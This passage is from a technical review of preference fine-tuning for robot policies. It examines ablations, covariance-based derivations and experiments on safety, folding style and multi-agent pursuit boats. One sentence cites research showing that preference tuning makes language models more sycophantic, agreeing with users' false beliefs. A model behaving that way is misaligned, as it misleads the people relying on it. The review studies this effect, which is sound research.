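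Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the ranking score and tuned the policy again. The figures below are averages over all the simulated tests.

| What decided the ranking | Success |
|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 29.5% |
| Success only, with random pairs of one success and one failure | 34.6% |
| Stage costs and the policy's own probability, without success | 34.4% |
| Success and the policy's own probability, without stage costs | 36.8% |
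| Success and stage costs, without the policy's own probability | 38.6% |
| All three | 43.1% |

Without the success label, the gain shrinks from 13.6 points to 4.8, so about two thirds of it depends on knowing which attempts succeeded. But the success label alone gains only 5.1 points. The parts reinforce each other, so the total can't be divided cleanly between them. One reason may be that the label treats all successes alike, so the preferred attempt in a random pair can be a clumsy success, while the other terms select a better one.

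The remaining 4.8 points do not measure what pure preference contributes either, because the stage costs in this experiment include measures of task progress, such as the distance between the hand and the object. A better test would tune for safety alone, with no success label and no credit for progress, but *GRAPE* does not include one. The ablation therefore supports the claim that comparisons carry task information, but much of that information was deliberately built into them.

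The result also doesn't show whether comparison is needed. Unlike the baseline, the tuned policy trained on its own best attempts, and simply imitating those attempts might have produced much of the gain.

### Using the failed half of each pair

In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a control for this with $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, which generate actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. When the robot was about to fail, an operator rewound it to just before the mistake, restored the scene and demonstrated the right movement by remote control. The failed stretch and the correction start from the same state, so they form a natural pair. Three rounds gave 90 to 161 pairs for each of four two-armed tasks, including inserting a USB plug and packing a pencil case.

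One group of policies learned from both halves of each pair. A control group used the same correction procedure and the same mixture of old and new data, but was trained to imitate the corrections, without the failed halves. Across the two models and four tasks, average success was 89% for the control policies and 96% for the policies trained on both halves, so failures fell by more than half. The robot also finished every task faster with the policies trained on both halves. These figures are better evidence than most in this field because each averages three training runs with 100 real rollouts per run.

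The failed attempts helped most in situations that the demonstrations had not covered, as expected from the argument about missing information. In a separate test after one round on a packing task, they raised the success rate from 90% to 94% with familiar starting positions, and from 75% to 91% with objects in new areas.

Results depend heavily on how the policy learns from the pairs. When Wu and colleagues compared whole trajectories, as in *GRAPE*, average success was 91%, only 2 points above the control. Their own method compares actions state by state, which they say avoids diluting the signal over a long attempt. It also keeps an imitation term and a penalty for moving far from the reference policy. After plain DPO on the packing pairs, which used neither, the policy succeeded in 13% of attempts from familiar positions and 5% from unfamiliar ones.

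### Later models and industrial use

Other work since *GRAPE* has mostly reported gains too, but has moved away from pure preference tuning. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) divides each attempt into stages and compares two attempts at a stage only if both completed the previous one. An attempt that grasps the object well and then drops it can still teach the policy how to grasp. The full system reaches 98.0% on SimplerEnv, the simulator used in *GRAPE*, but it adds online RL after the preference stage, so the contribution of the preferences cannot be determined from this figure. Xia and colleagues also report gains for OpenVLA from human interventions.

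The main industrial report is Physical Intelligence's *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), in which a VLA model practised folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct it. The team trained a second network to predict how many steps remained until success, and used it to mark each action as better or worse than expected. They then trained the policy on all the actions, with these marks as an extra input. When the robot is in use, this input is set to "better than expected".

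On the two hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso, the model had more than twice as many successes per hour after practice as before, and about half as many failures. For box assembly, successes per hour dropped after the first round of practice and rose to about twice the starting level after the second, so a study that stopped after the first round would have reported a loss.

Amin and colleagues learn from success labels and corrections, so most of their results estimate how much task tuning can help. One experiment comes closer to preference tuning because it required the robot to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot did this 97% of the time and worked quickly. The team built the preference into the definition of success, so the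 policy had to satisfy both the task and the preference. They do not report whether the policy still folded other clothes as well as before.

*BEE* (2026) instead uses human corrections to determine how freely RL can explore. It predicts how a person would correct the robot and how consistent that correction would be along each dimension of movement, then keeps RL close to the person's corrections where they agree and lets it explore where they vary. Average success on the real robot was 91.2%, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other RL methods. None of these newer studies repeats the comparison in *GRAPE* between a policy tuned for something like safety and one tuned only for completion. They confirm that human feedback can improve VLA models, but provide little evidence about how much task success is forgone by tuning for a different preference.

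### Folding clothes in a preferred way

Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) studied a preference about style in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*. They chose three ways each of folding trousers, sleeves and a T-shirt. For each preferred fold, they trained a reference diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations of a second fold. They then tuned it on 60 demonstrations of the preferred fold and 60 of the third fold, as examples of what the user did not want.

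The study compares plain fine-tuning, which imitates only the preferred demonstrations, with four preference losses: DPO, KTO, relative preference optimization (RPO) and the study's own method, RKO. RPO contrasts each preferred example with all the rejected ones in a training batch, and gives more weight to those whose camera images look similar. RKO combines this weighting with KTO's good-or-bad labels. Each policy folded each item ten times on real robots and earned partial credit for every correct pick and place, up to a score of 1.

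| Method | Trousers, mean | Sleeves, mean | T-shirt, mean | All nine folds, mean | Folds scoring below plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 | – |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 4 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 2 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 1 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0 |

RKO beat plain fine-tuning on all nine folds. With ten runs per fold, most of the individual differences could be chance, but the average advantage of 0.13 has a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.22, counting only variation between test runs. DPO did no better than plain fine-tuning on average, and on one way of folding sleeves it scored 0.35, compared with 0.56 for plain fine-tuning. Moletta and colleagues conclude that preference methods consistently outperform the baseline, but their figures support this for RKO and not for DPO.

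Another experiment varied the number of preferred demonstrations from 20 to 95 for one trouser fold and one sleeve fold. RKO beat plain fine-tuning in nearly every case. With only 20 demonstrations of the trouser fold, however, it was the worst method, and the robot often strayed into positions that the training data did not cover.

The preferred fold is itself the task here, so plain fine-tuning serves as the policy tuned only for success. The opportunity cost is its score minus RKO's, which is negative because RKO scored higher. Adding rejected demonstrations made the policy better at the preferred fold than imitation alone did, and they may require no extra work if they already exist from another project. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because 20 of the 60 preferred demonstrations differed between methods. People recorded those 20 by taking over during each policy's own runs.

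Moletta and colleagues did not retest the original fold after tuning, so their experiment cannot show whether the policy lost any earlier ability. They describe preference methods as better at retaining what the pretrained policy had learned, but a robot that could no longer do the original fold at all would have received the same scores.

### Gains from a weak starting policy

Critics of this view can accept all the gains and still argue that they are weak evidence about the effect of preferences. A policy that fails two thirds of the time will improve with almost any sensible training, and that improvement can hide a real loss of capability. In *GRAPE*, for example, tuning for safety produced a 9.5-point gain when a 15-point gain was possible.

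Gains of this size do not require preferences either. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), RL with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The corrections in *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* make the policy less sensitive to the random noise from which it generates actions. They do not teach it new behaviours, yet they raised success from 40% to 68% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 28% to 60% for GR00T N1.7. A policy that scores poorly before tuning can evidently already have considerable skill. If a preference method happened to make such a policy less sensitive to noise, the improvement would be attributed to the preferences.

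The best reply is the control in *FlowPRO*. Both groups of policies had extra training and human corrections, and adding the failed attempts to training still raised success from 89% to 96%, so a weak starting policy cannot explain that difference. Amin and colleagues offer some support from a strong starting policy. Their robot already folded T-shirts and shorts with close to the maximum success rate before it practised, and it still became considerably faster. Defenders can add that most robot laboratories have weak policies, and that for a robot that stacks two cubes in 2% of attempts, a loss relative to an ideal alternative is a minor concern.

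But the reply applies only to preferences that closely track task success. Chen and colleagues' pushing policy already succeeded in 98% of runs, so learning to avoid part of the workspace could hardly raise its success rate, and tuning mainly made it slower.

The gains may also fade as pretrained policies improve. If a policy succeeds in 32% of attempts at a task, five attempts include at least one success and one failure about 85% of the time, and a ranking like the one in *GRAPE* can contrast them. At 98% success, this happens about 10% of the time. In nearly all other cases, the ranking can only compare successful attempts by their safety, path or probability under the policy. The labels still express the preference, but they contain much less information about how to succeed. Operators who step in only when the robot is about to fail, as in *FlowPRO*, avoid this problem, but at 98% success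 they would make only about one correction every 50 attempts.

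## The view that costs come from conflict between preference and task

Chen and colleagues found that the same tuning method made their block-pushing policy slower but their stacking policy slightly more successful. They attribute the stacking gains to preferences that are well aligned with the task. Generalising this explanation gives a second view of capability costs, in which tuning makes a policy worse when, and only when, the preferred behaviour is a harder or less reliable way to do the task. This claim follows from the mathematics of the ideal tuned policy, which also gives the expected size of the loss and an upper limit on it.

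### The covariance result

Write $\tau$ for a whole run, $R(\tau)$ for its task return and $r(\tau)$ for its preference reward. If only success matters, $R$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failure. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of each run by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\eta = 1/\beta$ as the strength of tuning,

$$\pi_\eta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{\eta r(\tau)}}{Z(\eta)}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\eta}\log \pi_\eta(\tau) = r(\tau) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r].$$

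The second equation holds because the derivative of $\log Z$ is the average preference reward. Stronger tuning makes a run more common if people like it more than the average run, and rarer if they like it less. Multiplying by $R$ and averaging gives the effect on the task:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}\big[R\,(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r])\big] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(R, r).$$

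If, among the runs the policy currently produces, the ones people like tend to be worse at the task, the covariance is negative and tuning slightly harder lowers task performance. Tuning slightly harder raises performance if the liked runs tend to be better.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) contains this identity in a general form. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a version of it to explain why preference-tuned language models agree more often with users' false beliefs. They also give the exact change for any strength of tuning,

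$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(R,\, e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z(\eta)}.$$

Everything on the right-hand side comes from runs of the pretrained policy. In principle, a researcher could forecast how much a preference would reduce the success rate before any tuning, by recording rollouts, weighting each by $e^{\eta r}$ and computing the weighted success rate.

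Suppose a robot can take two routes. Route A succeeds 95% of the time and route B 80%, but people prefer B by one point of preference reward. The pretrained policy takes B in 30% of runs, and tuning multiplies the odds of B by $e^{\eta}$.

| Strength of tuning $\eta$ | Runs on route B | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 54% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 76% | 83.6% |
| 3 | 90% | 81.6% |
| no limit | 100% | 80% |

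If $p$ is the share of runs on route B, the covariance is $-0.15\,p(1-p)$, so success falls fastest when the policy uses both routes equally. Success never falls below 80%, the rate for the preferred route. If a tuned policy succeeded in only 70% of attempts, the choice of route alone could not explain the drop. Perhaps the policy had also forgotten part of how to follow route B. If people preferred route A instead, the same tuning would raise success towards 95%.

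The sign of the effect can change as tuning gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare answers with very high rewards can dominate the result. The equivalent for a robot might be a run in which it never moves and so never bumps into anything. Suppose half of the pretrained policy's runs are rough and succeed 80% of the time, one in a thousand fails because the robot stands still, and the rest are careful and succeed 95% of the time. The preference rewards are 0 for a rough run, 1 for a careful one and 3 for standing still. Success starts at 87.4% and rises to 90.0% at $\eta = 1$, then falls to 85.0% at $\eta = 2$ and 53% at $\eta = 3$. A study that tuned lightly would report that the preference helps, and the positive overall covariance between reward and success in the pretrained policy would support that conclusion.

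### What the result assumes

The derivation assumes that a policy can change the probability of each run separately. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains when this assumption is valid. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. If the world is deterministic, the actions determine everything after the starting state, and a policy that can remember its earlier actions can produce any reweighting of its runs. If the world's responses are partly random, reweighting whole runs also changes the probabilities of those responses, as though the robot could influence how objects fall.

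For example, suppose a robot can either slide a glass across a gap or carry it round. Sliding succeeds 20% of the time, earning a preference reward of 3, and otherwise breaks the glass, earning −3. Carrying it round earns 0. At $\eta = 1$, free reweighting multiplies the odds of sliding by $0.2e^{3} + 0.8e^{-3} \approx 4.1$, because it gives so much weight to the successful slides. A real policy chooses only whether to slide, so it should use the average reward of sliding, −1.8, and multiply the odds by $e^{-1.8} \approx 0.17$. Levine calls the behaviour produced by free reweighting risk-seeking, and corrects it by holding the probability of each outcome fixed and changing only the policy.

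With this correction, the covariance result still holds for a single choice followed by chance, if $R$ and $r$ are the average task return and average preference reward of each option. Averaging removes the effect of luck. A block dropped by pure bad luck lowers both success and people's opinion of the run, but tuning cannot exploit that connection. For longer runs, the calculation has to be done backwards from the last step, using the expected value of each later state. The correction doesn't change the two-route example, because its preference reward depends only on the route.

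The covariance must also be computed among runs from the same starting position and then averaged over positions, because a policy does not control where the objects start. Pooling all the runs can give the wrong answer. If easy positions lead to runs that are both successful and tidy, success and tidiness will correlate across the whole test set, even if tidier runs from any given position are more likely to fail.

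### One method, three preferences

Chen and colleagues came close to testing the conflict view directly by applying their method, FDPP, to one preference that plausibly hinders the task and two that plausibly help it. They treated each denoising round of the diffusion policy as a decision and scored only the finished action sequence, by adding up the preference rewards of the states it led to. They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, to make high-scoring sequences more likely. Because the KL divergence between finished sequences is hard to compute, they penalised an upper bound on it, the sum of the divergences in the individual rounds.

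| | Pushing: avoid an area | Stacking: centre the blocks | Stacking: match their orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred behaviour | 0% → 100% of runs avoid it | 3.9 → 0.9 cm off centre | 33° → 21° misaligned |
| Success | 98% → 90% | 88% → 92% | 88% → 96% |
| Average steps | 58 → 120 | 122 → 131 | 122 → 118 |

The stacking distances and angles were measured at the end of the run. All three success rates changed in the direction that the conflict view implies. But with about 50 test runs per policy, each change could be due to chance, and if the preferences had no effect, all three would still match the prediction about one time in eight. According to the paper's text, both stacking preferences also shortened runs, but its table shows that centring the blocks made runs about 9 steps longer. The pushing policy's slowdown is the only large effect.

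None of the pretrained policy's test runs in the pushing task avoided the forbidden area, so its success rate on a route that did is unknown. The result therefore can't be assumed to be a real case of the two-route example, with a 90% floor for the preferred route. If runs that avoided the area made up 1% of the pretrained policy's behaviour, tuning would have had to multiply their odds by nearly 10,000 to bring them to 99%. The detour may be harder, or the policy may be clumsy there because it had so little practice. Training a policy from the start on demonstrations that avoid the area would separate these explanations. If that policy also succeeded in about 90% of runs, the failures would be due to the route itself.

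The reward function, rather than the preference itself, may also explain part of the slowdown. People asked the pusher to stay out of one corner. The learned reward penalised that corner but also encouraged the pusher to move to the other side of the workspace. It did not reward finishing, and it credited each action sequence only for the states reached during that sequence. A policy could therefore get more reward by hovering on the favoured side than by taking the shortest permitted path to the block. Because runs ended after 200 steps, the added delay could also have turned some eventual successes into failures.

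The sweep over KL weights can be interpreted in these terms, because a smaller weight $\beta$ means a larger $\eta$. Chen and colleagues argue that the pushing policy performs poorly at small weights because it overfits to the preference reward and forgets its original objective. A conflict between preference and task would also make success fall as the penalty weakens, so the decline alone does not favour either explanation.

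The shape of the curve could distinguish conflict from other kinds of damage. Once every run avoids the forbidden area, weakening the penalty further cannot move any more runs from a good route to a bad one. If the reward depended only on avoiding the area, success would level off at that point under the conflict view, and a further fall would indicate another kind of damage. The same check works before avoidance is complete if success is computed separately for runs that satisfy the preference and runs that do not, because shifting runs between routes changes the overall success rate but not the two separate rates. FDPP's graded reward complicates this somewhat, because it also favours some permitted positions over others.

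### Tuning under a safety limit

FDPP leaves the task out of its reward, so a policy has no incentive to find a better way of doing what people prefer. Research on safe robots usually keeps the task reward and adds a limit:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $c_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the permitted average. In practice, training maximises task reward minus $\lambda$ times the safety cost and keeps adjusting $\lambda$. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is below.

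In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *GRAPE*, used this approach to tune a simulated household robot that finds objects, picks them up or fetches them. Coded rules counted violations such as repeated collisions in a corner, knocking over fragile objects or touching a hot stove. No person compared runs, so the experiment is evidence about conflicting objectives, not about preference labels. It is valuable because it includes the pretrained policy, a policy tuned only for the task, and two policies tuned for both task and safety. One of these two was trained with a fixed penalty for each violation, and the other with a limit on safety cost, set at 20% of the task-only policy's final level.

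| Policy | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained by imitation | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Tuned for the task only | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Fixed safety penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| Safety limit | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

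The policy trained with a fixed safety penalty lost 7 points on finding and 15.5 on fetching. These losses come from the way training applied the penalty rather than from safety itself, because a policy trained from the same pretrained network with a safety limit instead was both safer and more successful.

In theory, a fixed penalty should do just as well. The best policy under a limit also maximises task reward minus some constant multiple of the safety cost, except when it has to mix two policies. Adjusting $\lambda$ automatically helps find that multiple, and it also changes the course of training. Zhang and colleagues also tested several fixed penalties, and the adjustable weight gave higher success than any of them that met the same limit. This may be because a heavy penalty early in training teaches a still clumsy robot not to attempt the task.

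The limited policy beat the task-only policy by 2 to 4 points on each task. The significance levels reported for a correlation described below imply about 190 test runs. If the finding task had that many, the 95% interval for its 4.3-point advantage runs from about −3 to 12 points, so the two policies may be equally good. A real advantage would mean that task-only training had stopped short of its optimum, because a limit only removes policies and so cannot raise the best possible task return. Safety costs could still help training, because a collision produces a signal at once, while success or failure becomes clear only at the end of an episode.

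*SafeVLA* reports a correlation of −0.39 between safety cost and success across test runs of the task-only policy, meaning that safer runs succeeded more often. The covariance result would suggest that tuning for safety should then raise success, but the correlation could arise in either of two ways even if safer behaviour does not make success more likely. The test pooled runs from different rooms, and a cluttered room can cause both collisions and failures. Failed runs also tend to last longer, which leaves more time for violations to add up.

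After tuning with the limit, the correlation was −0.18. Zhang and colleagues treat this as no correlation because its p-value of 0.014 is above their 1% threshold. It is below the usual 5% threshold, however, so the link between safety and success weakened but probably did not vanish. The covariance shrank much more than the correlation because the tuned policy's safety costs also varied far less. Stronger tuning then has little left to gain, and a stricter limit of 10% slightly lowered success on the finding task. The preference seems to have helped the policy succeed until the easy improvements were gone, and then to have conflicted slightly with the task.

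### Restricting the safety objective to dangerous states

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that penalizing total safety cost makes robots too cautious even where there is no danger. They train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how unsafe the worst moment ahead would be if the robot acted as safely as it could. When the critic predicts no violation, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training leaves out the task reward and moves the policy towards safer actions.

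On a simulated indoor navigation task, this switch succeeded in 54% of 200 test episodes, with an average safety cost of 6.9. When Tayal and Nambi used the same critic as a penalty instead, success fell to 33% and the safety cost rose to 7.8. Here too, one policy is better on both measures, so much of the apparent conflict comes from the method. The reason may not be the one Tayal and Nambi give. Their penalty is zero whenever the critic expects no violation, so neither version interferes with the robot in safe places. Near danger, the penalty version pursues the task and safety together, while the switch pursues only safety.

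A second comparison on the same task is harder to attribute to bad training. With safety labels that recorded only whether the robot had collided, the average cost fell to 2.8, but success fell to 31%. Graded labels led to a higher success rate but also a higher average cost, so the two policies may lie on a genuine trade-off curve.

These success rates are also narrower than those in *SafeVLA*, because an episode counts only if the robot reaches its goal without a single violation. Safer driving can raise the rate even if the robot reaches the goal less often. The results therefore show that the switch produces more safe completions, but they cannot rule out a loss in the ability to complete the task, safely or not. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the limit on safety costs but takes the costs from a video model that predicts the results of the robot's actions.

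### One policy for several preferences

A safety limit fixes the level of safety, while multi-objective RL trains policies for different weightings of safety against other goals, so people can choose the balance. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes the two approaches as closely related. In *MO-VLA*, Yang, Wu and Jing (2026) trained a single VLA model that takes the weights as an extra input. One weight is for an efficiency objective, which rewards completing the task and slightly penalizes each step. The other is for safety, which here means low energy use and smooth movement. A language model turns an instruction such as "open the drawer carefully" into weights, for instance 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety.

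Over eight simulated tasks, average success was 64% for the imitation-trained policy, 88% after RL on the task alone and 90% for the multi-objective policy. The multi-objective policy did better than the task-only one on five tasks, equally well on one and worse on two, which were closing a drawer (81% compared with 89%) and opening a door (79% compared with 84%). Preferences and task success evidently need not conflict much, though the comparison is loose because the two policies were trained with different algorithms. The task-only policy learned with PPO, which trains on fresh experience, while the multi-objective one used algorithms that reuse old experience and often learn more from the same number of steps. Those algorithms might have achieved higher success if trained on the task alone.

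The averages also cover many weightings, which should not all affect the task equally. Task completion is part of the efficiency objective, so it gets less weight as safety gets more. At a safety weight of 1, a robot would score best by standing still, since this uses no energy and is perfectly smooth. A separate term prevents this by keeping the policy's actions close to the pretrained policy's. Success rates for each weighting would show where the conflict begins, but Yang and colleagues report only the average.

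Yang and colleagues report that, on the drawer-opening task, the efficiency reward falls and the safety reward rises as the instruction moves through five steps from "rapidly" to "precisely". Speed and smoothness therefore conflict within a policy that still completes the task in most attempts. When they removed the term that ties the policy to its pretrained version, success began to fluctuate widely, but the combined scores for efficiency and safety largely held up, so measuring only those scores would have missed the instability.

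### When a better policy removes the conflict

In the two-route example, the cost arises because route B succeeds only 80% of the time. If further training raises that to 93%, a policy that always takes B does better than the original policy's 90.5%, and the on-task cost disappears. But if the same training would have brought route A to 97%, an opportunity cost of 4 points remains. Whether the conflict has gone depends on which of these costs the study measures. Tuning can improve B in this way if it keeps the task reward, but not if it only shifts the policy between its existing behaviours.

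More training cannot remove every conflict between preference and task. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* proves a lower bound on the loss for three objectives whose best actions differ in some situations, and the argument is simpler for two. Suppose the task and the preference have different best actions in a share $\alpha$ of situations, and choosing anything other than an objective's best action lowers its score by at least $m$. In each of those situations, the policy can take the best action for at most one objective, so the combined loss is at least $\alpha m$ on average. For example, if the two objectives disagree in 10% of situations and a wrong choice lowers the chance of success, or of satisfying the preference, by at least 20 percentage points, the combined loss is at least 2 percentage points.

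The bound compares a policy with the best possible one for each objective. A weak pretrained policy is usually far below both, so it can improve at the task and the preference together even when they conflict. The policy with a safety limit in *SafeVLA* did this, and so did the safety-tuned version in *GRAPE*, though it gained less than the version tuned for completion. As policies approach the best achievable performance, they run out of room to improve at both. A preference can also keep conflicting with speed after it stops conflicting with success. If the shortest path crosses a forbidden area, a robot that must go around it will always need a longer path, but with enough time and practice it may reach the goal just as reliably.

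The view's weak point is its claim that tuning does no harm without a conflict. In the packing experiment by Wu and colleagues, preference and task agreed almost by construction, because people preferred an operator's correction to the robot's mistake. Plain DPO still produced a policy that usually failed. A bad route cannot explain the failure, because the operators had demonstrated the good one.

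## Evidence from multi-agent policies

Preference tuning can lower a team's success rate even when the preferred behaviour works as well as the old one. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each steps to its own left or right. They pass if both step left or both step right, and otherwise collide. Each pretrained robot steps right 5% of the time, so they pass in $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of meetings. People would prefer them to keep right. If tuning makes one robot step right 95% of the time and leaves the other unchanged, they pass in only 9.5% of meetings. If tuning changes both at the same pace, success drops to 50% when each steps right half the time, then returns to 90.5% when each steps right 95% of the time.

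The covariance result does not predict this dip because it assumes that tuning can make "both right" more common without also making "one left, one right" more common, which is impossible when the robots choose independently. Tuning each robot also changes the environment in which the other acts, so a tuned agent's success rate means little without a description of its partners.

Judging a team is also harder than judging a single robot. If a rater marks a whole run as bad because two robots collided, the label does not show which robot was at fault, and training may discourage a robot that did everything right. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

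Some preferred behaviours are also unstable. People may want two cars to slow down for each other at a junction, but each car can save time by going first while the other waits. If training continues on each car's own reward, the cars will probably stop slowing down for each other. This behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium, which is a joint policy where no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. When all agents share one reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, so this problem arises only when their rewards partly differ.

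Very few experiments address the capability cost of preference fine-tuning in multi-agent policies. *O-MAPL* (2025), which trains several agents directly from comparisons, describes multi-agent preference learning as underexplored, with only a few earlier studies. Most of the work since then either trains new policies instead of tuning pretrained ones, or measures how realistic the behaviour is instead of task success. The best direct evidence is a single simulated experiment, and none of the tuning experiments below used preference labels from people.

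### A swarm of unmanned boats

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*, trained five pursuer boats to defend an island against five faster evaders. The pursuers succeed only if they intercept every evader before it reaches the island. Each second, a pursuer turns slightly left or right or keeps its heading, and it can see other boats only within 1.5 km. The evaders head straight for the island without dodging.

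After 100 million training steps on the task reward, the pursuer boats succeeded in 85.3% of episodes. Kim and colleagues then tuned this policy for another 10 million steps towards each of three preferences: that pursuers stay inside a circle, that they avoid crossing each other's paths, and that each pursues a different evader. For each preference, a script written by ChatGPT labelled every pursuer in 10,000 recorded episodes as good or poor. The same script later measured how well the tuned boats satisfied the preference. The labels were therefore much more consistent than human labels would be, and they used exactly the same criteria as the final test.

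A reward model learned from pairs of boats in the same episode, one good and one poor, using the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives boat $i$ a single score $R_i$ at the end of the episode, and tuning maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t + \lambda \sum_i \gamma^T R_i\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the original task reward and $T$ the length of the episode. The objective has no KL penalty, so only the starting weights connect the tuned policy to the pretrained one.

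| | Stay in the circle | Avoid crossing paths | One pursuer per evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success (85.3% before tuning) | 84.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| Preference satisfaction | 67.7% → 72.4% | 38.6% → 45.0% | 51.6% → 59.9% |
| Correlation of preference and task rewards | −0.22 | +0.31 | +0.20 |
| Reward model accuracy, team labels | 99.9% | 80.6% | 84.0% |
| Reward model accuracy, agent labels | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.7% |

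The last two rows show the credit assignment problem. Leaving the circle is a fault in one boat's movement, and the reward model learned it equally well from either kind of label. Crossing paths and sharing out evaders involve several boats, and whole-team labels worked much worse for these. Kim and colleagues tuned no policies on team labels, so the experiment cannot show how much doing so would reduce task success.

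Labelling individual boats works partly because the pursuers are all alike. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing agents with different roles, such as attackers and defenders, is meaningless or misleading. Its method instead gives each agent its own expert, who compares different runs of that agent.

The 0.6-point fall in success for the circle preference is well within the reported spread of 1.3 points for the pretrained policy. The gains of 4.2 and 3.4 points are larger than the spread, but all three comparisons use the same baseline of 85.3%, so both gains would be inflated if that figure was low by chance. Kim and colleagues also searched for the best value of $\lambda$, which tends to overstate the performance of the chosen policies.

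A more serious gap is that no team trained for the extra 10 million steps on the task reward alone. If such a team would have reached 89% success, the crossing preference added almost nothing and the circle preference left success about 4 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Training also enforced the preferences only lightly, raising satisfaction by 5 to 8 points. Success could easily fall at higher levels of satisfaction.

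The correlations fit the conflict view. Success fell only after fine-tuning for the one preference with a negative correlation, and it rose most after fine-tuning for the preference with the highest correlation. But the reported p-values imply that each correlation comes from about 100 observations. The 95% intervals are therefore roughly −0.40 to −0.02 for the circle and 0.01 to 0.39 for one pursuer per evader, which barely exclude zero. The starting positions may also contribute to the correlations. Evaders that happen to approach from all sides are easy to divide among the pursuers and perhaps easy to stop, which would produce a positive correlation even if dividing them did not help the defence.

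### The collapse at high preference weights

Kim and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ for the circle and one-to-one preferences. Success stayed fairly stable and satisfaction rose as $\lambda$ increased to about 5, but success was 0% for both preferences when $\lambda$ was 25 or higher. They report a similar trend for crossing paths.

This drop exaggerates the loss of skill because an episode counts as a success only if the pursuers stop all five evaders. If they stop each evader independently with probability $q$, they succeed with probability $q^5$. A success rate of 85.3% then corresponds to stopping each evader 97% of the time. If the pursuers instead stopped each evader 50% of the time, they would succeed in only 3% of episodes.

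For the circle preference, a conflict with the task could explain much of the remaining drop in success. Satisfaction of the preference kept rising as success fell, which would be expected if boats stopped leaving the circle to meet evaders. A total loss of success is still surprising, because the preference and the task were largely compatible before tuning. At least 78% of the good labels came from successful episodes, even assuming that every boat behaved well in every failed one.

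With one pursuer per evader, satisfaction first rose and then fell as $\lambda$ increased, and a conflict alone cannot produce that pattern. Let $R_1$ and $P_1$ be the task return and total preference reward of the best joint policy at weight $\lambda_1$, and $R_2$ and $P_2$ those of the best joint policy at a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

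$$R_1 + \lambda_1 P_1 \ge R_2 + \lambda_1 P_2, \qquad R_2 + \lambda_2 P_2 \ge R_1 + \lambda_2 P_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(P_2 - P_1) \ge 0$, so $P_2 \ge P_1$. Giving the preference more weight should therefore never reduce the preference reward, however badly the preference conflicts with the task. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the two curves to the sign of the correlation. A positive correlation might explain why success and satisfaction fell together, but not why putting more weight on a preference made the boats worse at satisfying it.

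The learned reward may be part of the reason. Its 94.7% accuracy for this preference was presumably measured on episodes like those it had learned from, and the boats at $\lambda = 25$ behave very differently. Its overall level is also poorly determined, because adding the same number to all five boats' scores in an episode leaves every comparison between them unchanged. The labels therefore don't determine whether a tidy episode should score higher than an untidy one. The factor $\gamma^T$ makes this worse. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a positive score counts for 22% more if the episode ends 20 seconds sooner, and letting the first evader through may end it sooner than stopping all five.

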